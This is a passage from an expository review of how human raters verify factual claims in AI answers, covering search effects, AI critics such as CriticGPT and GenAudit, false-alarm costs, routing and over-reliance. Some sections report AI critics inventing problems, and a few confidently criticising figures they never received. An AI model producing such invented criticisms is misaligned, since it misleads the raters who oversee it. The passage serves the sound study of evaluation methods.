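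The three paragraphs cut the time by more than a quarter, and raters seem to have caught at least as many errors, but they also rejected more correct answers. For short facts, such as a location, the type of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, which can draw on text from all over the article, people with the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over those with the paragraphs could be due to chance. People with the paragraphs may have rejected answers that the paragraphs didn't fully confirm.

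The researchers also excluded articles for which participants hadn't opened the supporting material, and replaced people who repeatedly failed to open it. Ordinary raters may skip the evidence more often. A tool that shows the passages beside each claim, instead of behind a button, would at least make them harder to skip.

### Searches that mislead

Letting raters search freely may not be the safest choice. In five experiments reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), searching online made people more likely to believe false news.

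In the first experiment, 3,006 Americans judged popular articles within 48 hours of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common answer became the reference label. Encouraging people to search online raised the share of false or misleading articles they called true from about 30% to 36%, an increase of 5.7 percentage points.

In the second experiment, people judged an article and then judged it again after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large for articles about COVID-19 and for articles judged three to six months after publication, when there had been time for fact-checks to appear.

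Aslett and colleagues explain this with "data voids", topics on which search engines have little reliable material to return. Publishers of false stories use distinctive phrases and copy one another. Someone who searches for those phrases finds several pages making the same claim and takes the repetition as confirmation.

In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded people's Google queries and results. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable news source, compared with 21% of other queries. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Queries that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable source 63% of the time, while those that used "famine" without it never did.

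People whose search results included many unreliable sites were more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. Those who saw only highly rated sites were no more or less likely to believe it than people who hadn't searched. This suggests that good sources prevent the harm from searching but don't necessarily help people spot a false story. The comparison wasn't randomised, though, and people with weaker digital skills were more likely to search by pasting in the headline, which could have affected the results they saw.

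### How far this applies to paid raters

Paying people and requiring them to search does not prevent the problem. In the fifth experiment, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had to search to receive full pay, and the effect on false articles was 10.7 points, the largest of the five experiments.

Some features of the study do limit what it implies for checking AI answers:

- Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 15 points in the fifth experiment. People became more willing to accept whatever they were checking. They caught fewer false articles but also rejected fewer true ones, or left fewer undecided.
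- The fact-checkers often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. When the researchers kept only articles with a clear majority, the effect pointed the same way but was no longer significant in two of four studies.
- The articles were popular news stories, many from outlets that copy one another. A wrong date that an LLM has made up probably has no such network of pages behind it, so a search is more likely to find the right date or nothing. The danger is greater when the LLM has repeated a widespread myth.

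Other studies found that searching helps. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, had Mechanical Turk workers rate how misleading 368 news articles were. Some workers only read the article. Others had to search for evidence and paste in their search terms and the best link they found. A third group reviewed up to four links that the searchers had submitted.

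A single worker's ratings correlated with a professional journalist's at 0.46 when the worker did no research, and at 0.52 when the worker either searched for evidence or reviewed links other people had found. The gap grew when the researchers averaged several workers' ratings. About 15 workers who had searched for themselves matched a panel of three journalists, while 54 workers who did no research couldn't match a panel of two. Workers agreed with each other most when they reviewed other people's links, but in panels of five or more, those who searched individually agreed better with the journalists. Resnick and colleagues suggest this is because workers who read the same links make the same mistakes.

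Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. A correlation measures how closely raters' ordering of articles matches a journalist's, so it doesn't change if everyone becomes a little more lenient. Aslett and colleagues counted how often people called a false article true, which rises with leniency. Some of the articles came from the same research group's collection.

Differences between the raters may also explain part of the gain in the study by Resnick and colleagues. Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification task, compared with 41% of those who only read the article, so the searchers who passed may have been more diligent to begin with. The researchers also required a link to the best evidence, which might have made people search more carefully, but they did not test that requirement separately.

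*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023) is a smaller study with a similar result. In it, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos and then searched the internet, after which their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Searching can therefore help or harm, depending on the topic and on what people find. The person running the task has some control over what they find.

### Rules for sources and searches

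Raters need to know which sources are acceptable before they start. A rule could accept official records, reference works and established news organisations, and require two independent sources for anything else. Two sites that carry the same text count as one source. The page an answer cites can be one piece of evidence, but it shouldn't settle whether a claim is true.

When writing queries, raters should name the subject of a claim and leave out the part in doubt. To check whether Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911, for example, a rater should search for "Marie Curie Nobel Prizes" rather than the claim itself. Software that builds its query from the claim may have the same weakness as a person who pastes a headline into a search engine, at least when it searches the open web.

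Search engines now often place an AI summary above the results, so raters can see a verdict that the evaluation's designers did not plan to show them. In an experiment reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Spiro, 2025), 2,004 people viewed mock search pages with or without such summaries. Those who saw a summary moved towards its position on four public issues.

The experiment measured attitudes, not whether people could spot errors, but its results are reason enough to hide AI summaries from raters who should label without AI help. The summaries also vary with the query. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre, found that searching for "15 minute city segregation" returned a notably different summary from searching for "15-minute cities", although most summaries for conspiratorial queries rejected the conspiracy theory.

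### When no evidence turns up

Raters often find no evidence that settles a claim, and they guess if they have no rule for such cases. Si and colleagues let raters answer only "true" or "false". One rater read the paragraphs about the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, found only a couple of tours mentioned, and still marked the claim true. The people in the dataset study seem to have guessed in the other direction, rejecting correct answers that the three paragraphs didn't fully confirm. Accepting unconfirmed claims reduces recall, while rejecting them raises the false alarm rate.

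A "not enough evidence" label lets raters avoid guessing, but they may need encouragement to use it. In the study by Resnick and colleagues, workers chose that option in under 3% of ratings. One of the four journalists chose it for 54 of the articles, or about 15%.

Jain and colleagues told raters that a claim is accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it. This rule reduces false alarms on ordinary facts that nobody writes about. But it could let through an invented detail, such as a fictitious meeting between two real people, because nobody has had a reason to deny it. Raters could also label claims "unsupported" or "disputed", but Jain and colleagues counted both as "inaccurate" when scoring. A project that measures factual errors should report the labels separately.

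A workable procedure requires raters to try at least two differently worded queries and check one standard reference source before choosing "not enough evidence". If the rater saw only retrieved passages, the claim should go to someone who can open the full documents or search freely. That person should consider whether a source would have mentioned the fact if it were true. For example, if a complete list of Nobel laureates leaves out a name, that is strong evidence that the person did not win the prize, but if a short news item leaves out a date, that is not strong evidence that the date is wrong.

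### Logging the evidence

If a rater records a label without the evidence for it, an auditor has to redo all the work to check it. A useful log for the false claim about Marie Curie's second prize would contain the following.

| Record | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and its original sentence | "She won it again", expanded to "won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" | Whether splitting changed the meaning |
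| Search queries | "Marie Curie Nobel Prizes" | Whether the wording assumed the claim was true |
| Page, publisher and date of visit | The Nobel Prize organisation's page on the 1911 Chemistry prize | Whether the source meets the rules |
| Exact quotation | The sentence that names her as the winner | Whether the page contains it and it settles the claim |
| Saved copy of the page | A PDF or screenshot | What the rater saw, if the page later changes |
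| Label and reason | False, because the 1911 prize was in Chemistry | Whether the label follows from the evidence |
| AI text on screen | None | Whether an AI could have influenced the label |

Saving copies of the web pages that raters need is worth the storage space. Resnick and colleagues had to drop six articles because the pages had disappeared by the time journalists came to rate them, only two or three months after crowdworkers had rated them.

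Software can enforce part of the log. Jain and colleagues had people write example fact-checks to train their AI, and a program rejected any submission that didn't meet three requirements. Each explanation had to cite at least one piece of evidence, each piece of evidence had to appear in an explanation, and each quotation had to match the search results word for word. These checks catch invented or misremembered quotations but not untrustworthy sources or irrelevant quotations, so a person still has to read a sample.

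Automatic recording saves raters from copying queries by hand, but it can fail without anyone noticing. The plug-in that Aslett and colleagues used captured 73% of the judgments of false articles by people who had to search, compared with 91% by people who didn't have to. Audits should therefore include labels with missing records, and raters should redo those they can't support.

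## Showing raters critiques written by an AI

Raters who have a search engine or retrieved passages still have to notice which statements need checking, and an AI critique can point these out. For example, a critique of the answer about Marie Curie might quote "she won it again" and explain that her 1911 prize was in Chemistry.

### How developers build a critic

At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a critic on examples that people had written. It looked for flaws in summaries that answered a question about a short passage. The training had three steps:

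1. Labellers wrote questions and summaries, and a model learned to write similar summaries.
2. Labellers wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the model learned to write similar critiques.
3. Labellers marked whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict those marks.

In one example, a story about "king Steve" takes place inside the video game Minecraft. A summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the summary should mention the game.

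The model wrote a critique whenever asked, even if the summary was perfect. So the researchers also trained it to predict whether a summary had any flaw, which let a developer request critiques only where a flaw seemed likely.

Labellers saw up to eight critiques of each summary, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be. Labellers could click a button to copy a critique into their own form and edit it there.

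McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built a later OpenAI critic, CriticGPT, which reviewed computer code rather than statements about the world. They trained it mainly on errors that they already knew about:

1. Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written, inserting subtle bugs and describing each one.
2. The critic wrote several critiques of the altered code. Contractors scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed serious problems, whether it invented problems or raised trivial ones, and how good it was overall.
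3. The researchers trained the critic on the overall scores with RLHF, as developers do with chatbots.

Contractors were asked to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which kept the bugs from being too easy to find. Knowing the bug also made critiques easier to judge. Contractors agreed less when they compared critiques of unaltered code, and a critic trained only on those comparisons performed much worse.

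Instead of training a critic model, a developer can prompt a general model to criticise an answer, as in a study of climate questions that used GPT-4.

### What critiques added for summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to write as many different criticisms of a summary as they could, with no time limit. Some summaries were written by the AI, some by people, and some by people who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect. Six labellers worked on each question, and each saw one of these three kinds of summary, with or without AI critiques.

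Labellers found about 50% more flaws when shown AI critiques than without them, in roughly the same time. Most of the flaws they reported came directly from the critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

The people who had written the misleading summaries checked which labellers had found the intended flaw and which of the other criticisms were valid, because more criticisms are useful only if they are correct.

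| Misleading summaries | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (estimate) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. If 0.96 valid criticisms make up 71% of the total, the total is 1.35 and 0.39 are invalid. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, but labellers made about 70% more invalid ones because they made more criticisms overall.

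Most of the extra flaws were minor, and most were omissions from the summary. Criticisms about accuracy increased modestly. The labellers also came from the same pool as the people whose critiques had trained the model, so its critiques may have suited them unusually well. Still, the result for intended flaws is good evidence that critiques helped people find specific errors they would otherwise have missed.

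With the critiques, labellers' average rating of the AI's summaries also fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and the share of these summaries with at least one criticism rose from 54% to 78%. Raters who see critiques are therefore likely to be harsher, which can distort comparisons with scores from raters who don't see them.

An answer can contain errors even when an AI model's critique points out none. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognise some flawed summaries but not explain the flaws in a critique, and this gap didn't clearly shrink as the models got larger.

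### What CriticGPT found in code

McAleese and colleagues compared the AI critics with contractors from the pool that reviewed ChatGPT's answers. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, a programming language, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attribute this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, but also to people sometimes lacking specialised knowledge and to some bugs being very hard to spot.

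Other contractors also compared critiques of code with naturally occurring bugs, without knowing who had written each critique. They preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

Some contractors wrote their reviews with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors without help, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. These reviews contained more invented or trivial problems than reviews by people alone, but fewer than CriticGPT's, so the contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments.

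Checking a critique is probably easier for code than for facts. The contractors could run the program to see whether a reported bug was real. A rater who reads that a date is wrong has to find a reliable source, and may never find one.

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on more ordinary answers, taken from ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

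CriticGPT picked the answers for review, so part of that difference may exist because it picked worse ones. Finding worse answers is useful, but it isn't the same as helping a person see an error. The comparison also doesn't separate factual errors from other faults. Nobody checked the 24% against known errors, so some reviewers may have accepted problems that CriticGPT invented.

### A timed test with planted errors

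*GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that checks an AI's text against a source document. The tool shows the document next to the text, marks unsupported words in red, suggests replacements and links each sentence to the evidence for it. Its model learned from Wikipedia summaries that people had corrected.

For the user study of GenAudit, GPT-3.5 summarised BBC news articles and then planted factual errors in its own summaries. It was prompted to change at most five or six words and make the errors hard to detect, for instance by replacing a name with another from the article. People had three minutes to check each summary, and they checked 48 with GenAudit's marks and 48 without.

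Raters found 62.2% of the wrong words unaided and 79.4% with GenAudit, a statistically significant difference. The fixed time limit makes the comparison more convincing, because the assisted group's advantage did not come from working longer.

However, the paper doesn't report these people's precision (the share of the words they marked that really were wrong) or their false alarm rate. So GenAudit may have helped them find more errors, encouraged them to mark more words of every kind, or both. The researchers chose only four participants, the best of 23 candidates. Less careful raters might gain more from GenAudit's marks or accept more bad ones.

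### What planted errors can and cannot show

Planted errors are known in advance, so the recall figure includes errors that every rater missed. Planting them also provides enough errors to study. In another part of the GenAudit study, only 1.1% of the words in GPT-3.5's document summaries were wrong, so many summaries would have contained no errors for raters to find.

Planted errors may not resemble an AI's own mistakes. A rater can find a replaced name by comparing one word with the article, but natural errors can require more interpretation. For example, a summary by Google's Gemini reported a fire at a workplace where burnt toast had only set off the alarm. A rater who does well on swapped names might still miss an error like this.

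Using only natural errors that people have already found creates a different bias. McAleese and colleagues tested both natural and inserted bugs, and they point out that bugs caught in ordinary review are usually easier to spot. The inserted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average. Neither set represents all the errors in a model's output.

Planting errors also makes them more common than they normally are, which makes a critic's warnings look more reliable. Suppose a critic has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If 50 of 100 claims are false, it flags 40 false claims and 5 true ones, so 89% of its warnings are correct. If only 5 of the 100 are false, the same recall and false alarm rate lead it to flag 4 false claims and 9 or 10 true ones, so only about 30% of its warnings are correct.

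A test with planted errors should include many untouched answers and report the false alarm rate on them. Raters also shouldn't know how many errors to expect, or they may keep searching until they reach that number.

### Errors found and errors invented

CriticGPT and GenAudit each have a setting that changes how readily they report a problem. Settings that find more real errors also produce more false alarms.

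For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{score} = R + \lambda n$$

Here $R$ is the predicted human rating of the critique, $n$ is the number of passages it objects to, and $\lambda$ sets how much each of those passages adds to the score. Suppose one critique objects to two passages and has a predicted rating of 2.0, while a longer one objects to five and has a predicted rating of 1.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the shorter critique scores higher, 2.2 to 1.9. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the longer one does, 2.9 to 2.6. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented and trivial ones. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would be best for human raters.

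GenAudit's marks come from a model that rewrites each sentence to fit the source document. In the more sensitive setting, the software finds words in the rewrite to which the model gave a low probability and tries the next most likely word instead, which leads to more marks. Krishna and colleagues tested this on summaries of news articles, doctor-patient conversations, and Reddit posts. Recall rose from about 40% to 60%, while precision fell from 95% to 40%.

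About 4% of the words in those summaries were wrong. For 10,000 words, the figures mean roughly the following.

| GenAudit setting | Wrong words marked (of 400) | Correct words marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 | 8 | 95% |
| More sensitive | 240 | 360 | 40% |

The more sensitive setting marks 80 more wrong words but also makes about 350 more false marks. These results may overstate the accuracy of both settings, because the annotators who set the reference labels saw GenAudit's suggestions as they worked and could have missed errors that it missed.

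The trade-off between precision and recall varies by model. On the same summaries, GPT-4 had a recall of 41%, almost equal to that of GenAudit's standard setting, but a precision of only 28.5%. A better critic can therefore find as many errors with far fewer false alarms, so a project should compare critics before adjusting the sensitivity of one.

### Critiques of answers about climate change

Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) tested critiques on factual questions in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*. Their raters had a relevant educational background and had passed an admission test. They scored short AI answers on four qualities of presentation, such as tone, and four of content, such as accuracy and completeness. They could look things up briefly, but the instructions advised against extensive research.

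GPT-4 prepared the help in four steps:

1. It picked one to three key statements from the answer.
2. It named a Wikipedia article likely to support the answer.
3. It chose the three most relevant paragraphs for each key statement.
4. It wrote a critique for each of the eight qualities. For those about content, it had to quote the paragraphs word for word if it disagreed with the answer.

Raters saw the critiques but not the full paragraphs. They could check a quotation's meaning only by looking it up themselves.

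To test whether the critiques helped, the researchers wrote 30 examples that each had one known problem. At least two of the three raters caught the problem in 77% of the examples with critiques and in 60% without them. The difference is about five examples, too few to rule out chance. The examples also seem to cover every kind of problem in the framework, including style and tone, so the result doesn't measure factual errors alone.

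A second comparison counted the problems that raters reported in GPT-4's answers. Raters with critiques reported the most, and raters who had never seen critiques reported the fewest. Raters who worked without critiques but had seen them in earlier studies came in between. Bulian and colleagues suggest that critiques had taught these raters what to look for. The raters may also have become stricter. Either way, comparisons of assisted and unassisted ratings should use unassisted raters who haven't used the critic before.

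Bulian and colleagues also argue that raters did not follow the critiques blindly, because those who found a critique unhelpful gave the answer a higher rating. This is weak evidence, because a good answer gets a high rating and leaves a critic with little to say, so raters would find the critique unhelpful even if they fully accepted it. The researchers warn that a critic could report false problems and convince raters of them.

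### When a good error detector doesn't help readers

A critic can catch most errors without making people better at judging what is true. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political news headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines. Others also saw fact checks by people, saw fact checks by ChatGPT, or could click to see ChatGPT's. The researchers asked half of the participants whether they believed each headline and the other half whether they would share it.

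ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

The study measured discernment, the share of true headlines that a person believes minus the share of false ones. Participants who always saw ChatGPT's fact checks scored 4.5 points lower than those who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who could choose whether to see them scored about the same as those who saw none. Fact checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points.

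ChatGPT's false alarms caused some of the harm, lowering belief by about 13 points in the four true headlines it had called false. Belief also rose by 9 points in the two false headlines it was unsure about. The human fact checks helped mostly by raising belief in true headlines, by 16 points, and barely changed belief in false ones. A critic that only points out problems can't provide this benefit.

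Participants followed ChatGPT's verdicts only loosely. If they had disbelieved every headline it called false and believed the rest, they would have believed 16 of the 20 true headlines and two of the 20 false ones, for a discernment of 70 points. They would have completely disbelieved the four true headlines it called false, but their actual belief in those headlines fell only partly.

The result is a poor guide to how many errors paid raters would catch in model answers with a modern critic. The participants reported their own beliefs about political news headlines, on which many people already have opinions, and were not asked to look for errors. ChatGPT also often responded that it had no information about the event, which a current model with web search could often look up. The result does show that a critic's recall is a weak indicator of its value to people, which also depends on its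 false alarms and on how people respond to it.

### Do newer critics help people more?

The studies above used models from 2022 to 2024. Current models are much better at finding errors, but the few newer experiments with people found little or no gain, and none tested critiques of factual answers.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave people multiple-choice exam questions that were too hard for most of them. Some people read two AI solutions before answering, and others also read two AI critiques of those solutions. The critiques raised accuracy on maths questions from 53.1% to 56.3% when a smaller AI model had written the text, and from 68.8% to 70.3% when a larger one had. With the smaller model, they raised accuracy on English reading questions from 59.4% to 67.2%.

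If each test had 64 questions, as the earlier tests in the same study did, these gains amount to two, one and five questions. Adding a round in which the AI criticised its own critiques lowered accuracy in all three cases. Wen and colleagues call their results encouraging, but this is thin evidence that people benefit from AI critiques. Their stronger results come from experiments in which people criticised other people's work.

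*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which people used an AI model to answer questions outside their own knowledge. People given more structured help were no more accurate overall than people who simply consulted the model. This is a harder comparison than critiques against no help, because the comparison group already had an accurate AI to ask.

People also don't reliably notice when an AI's assessment is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with only 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They changed their own ratings at similar rates whether the AI was wrong (21% of cases) or right (17%). In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), showing annotators suggested labels for subjective tasks made them more confident but not faster.

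Newer critics may invent fewer errors. *Sem-Detect* (2026) counted invented claims in reviews of scientific papers. Human reviews contained 0.32 on average, and reviews by AI models between 0.03 and 0.17. But an LLM did the counting, and the researchers suggest that AI reviewers may make fewer mistakes because their comments are more cautious and superficial. That would be the same trade-off, in which a critic invents fewer errors by taking fewer risks.

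AI critics still invent some problems, and these can be hard to recognise. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gave AI reviewers only the text of papers, and a few still wrote confident, specific criticisms of figures they had never received. Such cases were rare, but a reader who didn't know what the AI had received would have no reason to doubt the criticisms, so raters should be told which documents the critic could see.

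None of these newer studies measures both recall and false alarms for people who check factual answers with a current critic, so it is hard to say how much better current critics have made human raters. The experiment would be easy to set up with existing tools.

### What a critic's false alarms cost

When a critique reports an error that isn't there, the rater either spends time dismissing it or believes it and gives a wrong label. After enough false alarms, raters may stop reading the critiques and miss the correct warnings.

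Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a simple formula for deciding whether a comment is worth showing. They developed it for OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, a successor to CriticGPT, but it also fits factual checking. If $p$ is the chance that a comment is correct, its expected value is

$$p \cdot C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verify}} - (1 - p) \cdot C_{\text{alarm}}$$

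$C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost avoided by catching a real error, $C_{\text{verify}}$ is the cost of checking the comment, and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ is the damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth showing when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{verify}} + C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{alarm}}}$$

Suppose it takes three minutes to check a comment, catching a real error is worth 12 minutes of a rater's time, and a false alarm does another three minutes' worth of damage. The break-even precision is then 6/15, or 40%. If a false alarm does 12 minutes' worth of damage, perhaps because the labels will be used to test AI judges, the break-even precision rises to 15/24, or about 63%. A critic with 40% precision, like GenAudit in its more sensitive setting, would break even in the first case and do more harm than good in the second.

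Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modest loss of recall to reduce false alarms, because they expected programmers to ignore an AI reviewer that raised too many. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate doesn't measure precision, since people can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

Rating projects have somewhat different priorities from code review. A programmer can ignore a review tool, but a project manager can pay raters to read every comment. Missing a real error may also matter more when the label will be a reference label. A more sensitive critic can therefore make sense if raters have enough time to check its comments, but it makes little sense under a tight time limit.

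Good evidence reduces the time raters lose to false alarms, because they can check each objection faster. In 86% of cases in the GenAudit study, the sentences the tool highlighted were enough to determine whether a summary sentence was accurate. A critique should quote the disputed statement and the source passage that contradicts it, with a link to the source. Raters should open the source before they accept the objection.

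Before using a critic on a whole project, the manager can run a pilot to measure whether it makes raters reject more correct answers. One group of raters works with the critic and another without it, on a set of answers that experts have already checked, most of which contain no errors. If the critic raises recall but also causes many wrong rejections, as GPT-4's suggestions did in the study by Subbiah and colleagues, a second rater should check every rejection, without seeing the critique, before it becomes a label.

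## Deciding what AI help to show and which items to leave to the AI

A checking model can show a rater its critique, search results, quotes from sources, a label marking a statement accurate or inaccurate, and a confidence score. Whoever runs the project has to choose which of these to show, and can also accept the model's label on some items without asking a person.

Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested both choices on the same 1,918 sentences, taken from answers that Google's Gemini (then called Bard) gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the reference.

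### The checker and its confidence

The researchers fine-tuned a Gemini model on fact-checks written by people. The model split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and rated the whole sentence "accurate" only if every claim was accurate.

| Part of the output | Example |
|---|---|
| Search results | Queries such as "recommended daily value of vitamin c", with links and snippets |
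| Quotations | One page says adults need 40 mg a day, and a US food database lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries |
| Reasoning | 100 g supplies more than an adult needs in a day, so strawberries are a good source |
| Verdict | Accurate |
| Confidence | High (95%) |

To get the confidence score, Jain and colleagues ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 per sentence on average. The most common verdict became the AI's label, and the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict became its confidence. If 24 of 33 runs said "accurate", for example, the confidence was 73%. The confidence could not fall below 50%, because there were only two possible verdicts.

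The score was fairly well calibrated, meaning the AI's labels were right about as often as the score implied. A project can't use a poorly calibrated score to decide which items need a person.

### Which items to leave to the AI

In the first experiment, 475 people recruited through Prolific checked the sentences without AI help, although they could search the web. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Individual raters matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and the AI matched it 87.7% of the time. Taking the majority vote of several raters narrowed the gap, but the AI stayed ahead. (The paper gives the majority vote's accuracy as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.)

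The raters did better than the AI where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' label on these 280 sentences and kept the AI's label on the other 1,638, an arrangement often called routing. Accuracy on the full set rose to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain over the AI alone.

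The size of that gain depends on how many items go to people and how much better people are on them:

$$\text{accuracy after routing} = A + s\,(h - a)$$

Here $A$ is the AI's accuracy on all items, $s$ is the share of items that people label, and $h$ and $a$ are people's and the AI's accuracy on those items. In this study, $s$ was 280/1,918, or 14.6%, so the gain was 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 percentage points. Sending more items to people would raise $s$ but shrink $h - a$, because people have less of an advantage over the AI where it is more confident. Routing was no longer more accurate than the AI alone once the threshold reached about 74%.

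Most of the errors remaining after routing are in items that no person has looked at. The reported figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, while the raters were wrong on about 80 of their 280. Those 125 are also the AI's most confident errors. Jain and colleagues report accuracy but not recall or false alarm rates, so it isn't clear how many of the inaccurate sentences each arrangement caught.

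### What to show raters on the uncertain items

Next, Jain and colleagues split new sessions of raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without AI help. Another saw only the search results, and a third saw the search results and the selected quotations (evidence-only assistance). Six groups saw combinations that added the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. The last group saw two complete outputs that reached opposite verdicts.

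On the 280 uncertain sentences, only evidence-only assistance made a significant difference. It raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, with a p-value of 0.023. That is modest evidence, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and testing nine things makes one lucky result fairly likely. (A figure caption gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the accuracy on the two subsets in the table below fits 67.3%.)

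The overall figures combine two opposite effects, which Jain and colleagues separated by checking whether the AI's verdict was right. Raters over-rely on the AI when they do worse with its help than without it on items it gets wrong. They under-rely on it when they still answer wrongly on items it gets right.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right (about 169) | AI's verdict wrong (about 111) |
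|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is an estimate calculated from the other two in its row. The same calculation matches the printed figures in the first two rows to within about half a point.

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts judged about 25 more sentences correctly where the AI was right and about 18 fewer where it was wrong. The net gain of seven sentences out of 280 could easily be due to chance. Even with full help, raters misjudged 14% of the sentences the AI labelled correctly, so they relied on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

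Some kinds of AI help caused more over-reliance than others. Showing raters the AI's verdict and confidence score, without reasoning or quotations, significantly lowered their accuracy where the AI was wrong. Showing only the verdict also lowered it, but not significantly. Showing only search results neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored them or because long lists take effort to read.

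Quotations may have helped because a checker can collect good evidence and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the evidence can still reach the right answer, but may not after also reading a fluent argument for the wrong one. Jain and colleagues point out that such cases complicate their definition of over-reliance, since they counted an output as wrong if its final verdict was wrong, even if every earlier step was sound.

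Si and colleagues found the same pattern, with a break-even point at about 70% AI accuracy. The figures above give a break-even point of about 74%, assuming raters would respond to each kind of help in the same way on other items, where the AI is more often right.

| How often the AI is right | Raters with evidence only | Raters with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
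| 60% | 73% | 70% | 60% |
| 75% | 75.5% | 75.8% | 75% |
| 90% | 78% | 82% | 90% |

Showing raters the AI's verdicts works better than showing them just the evidence only when the AI is right often enough that a project could simply accept its labels. This calculation is rough because items on which the AI is confident are probably easier for people too. But it is consistent with an experiment by Jain and colleagues. They gave raters quotations where the AI was unsure and fuller help where it was moderately confident, and this worked no better than giving everyone the same help.

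### Arguments for both sides

Showing raters a case for each answer may reduce over-reliance, because it doesn't tell them which answer the AI chose. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw two opposed outputs did not over-rely on the AI. But their accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly below that of raters without help. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the help did not improve their accuracy on items where the AI's label was right.

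The set-up may have been a poor test of the idea, because Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the checker to argue for a given side. They showed the best output with an "accurate" verdict and the best with an "inaccurate" verdict from its 50 runs on each sentence, so one of the two was simply a mistaken fact-check.

Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, ran a different version in which they gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question an AI model that was right on three of the four. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

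People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, a difference too small to rule out chance. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than those who hadn't, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. These participants also moved less towards the AI's answer.

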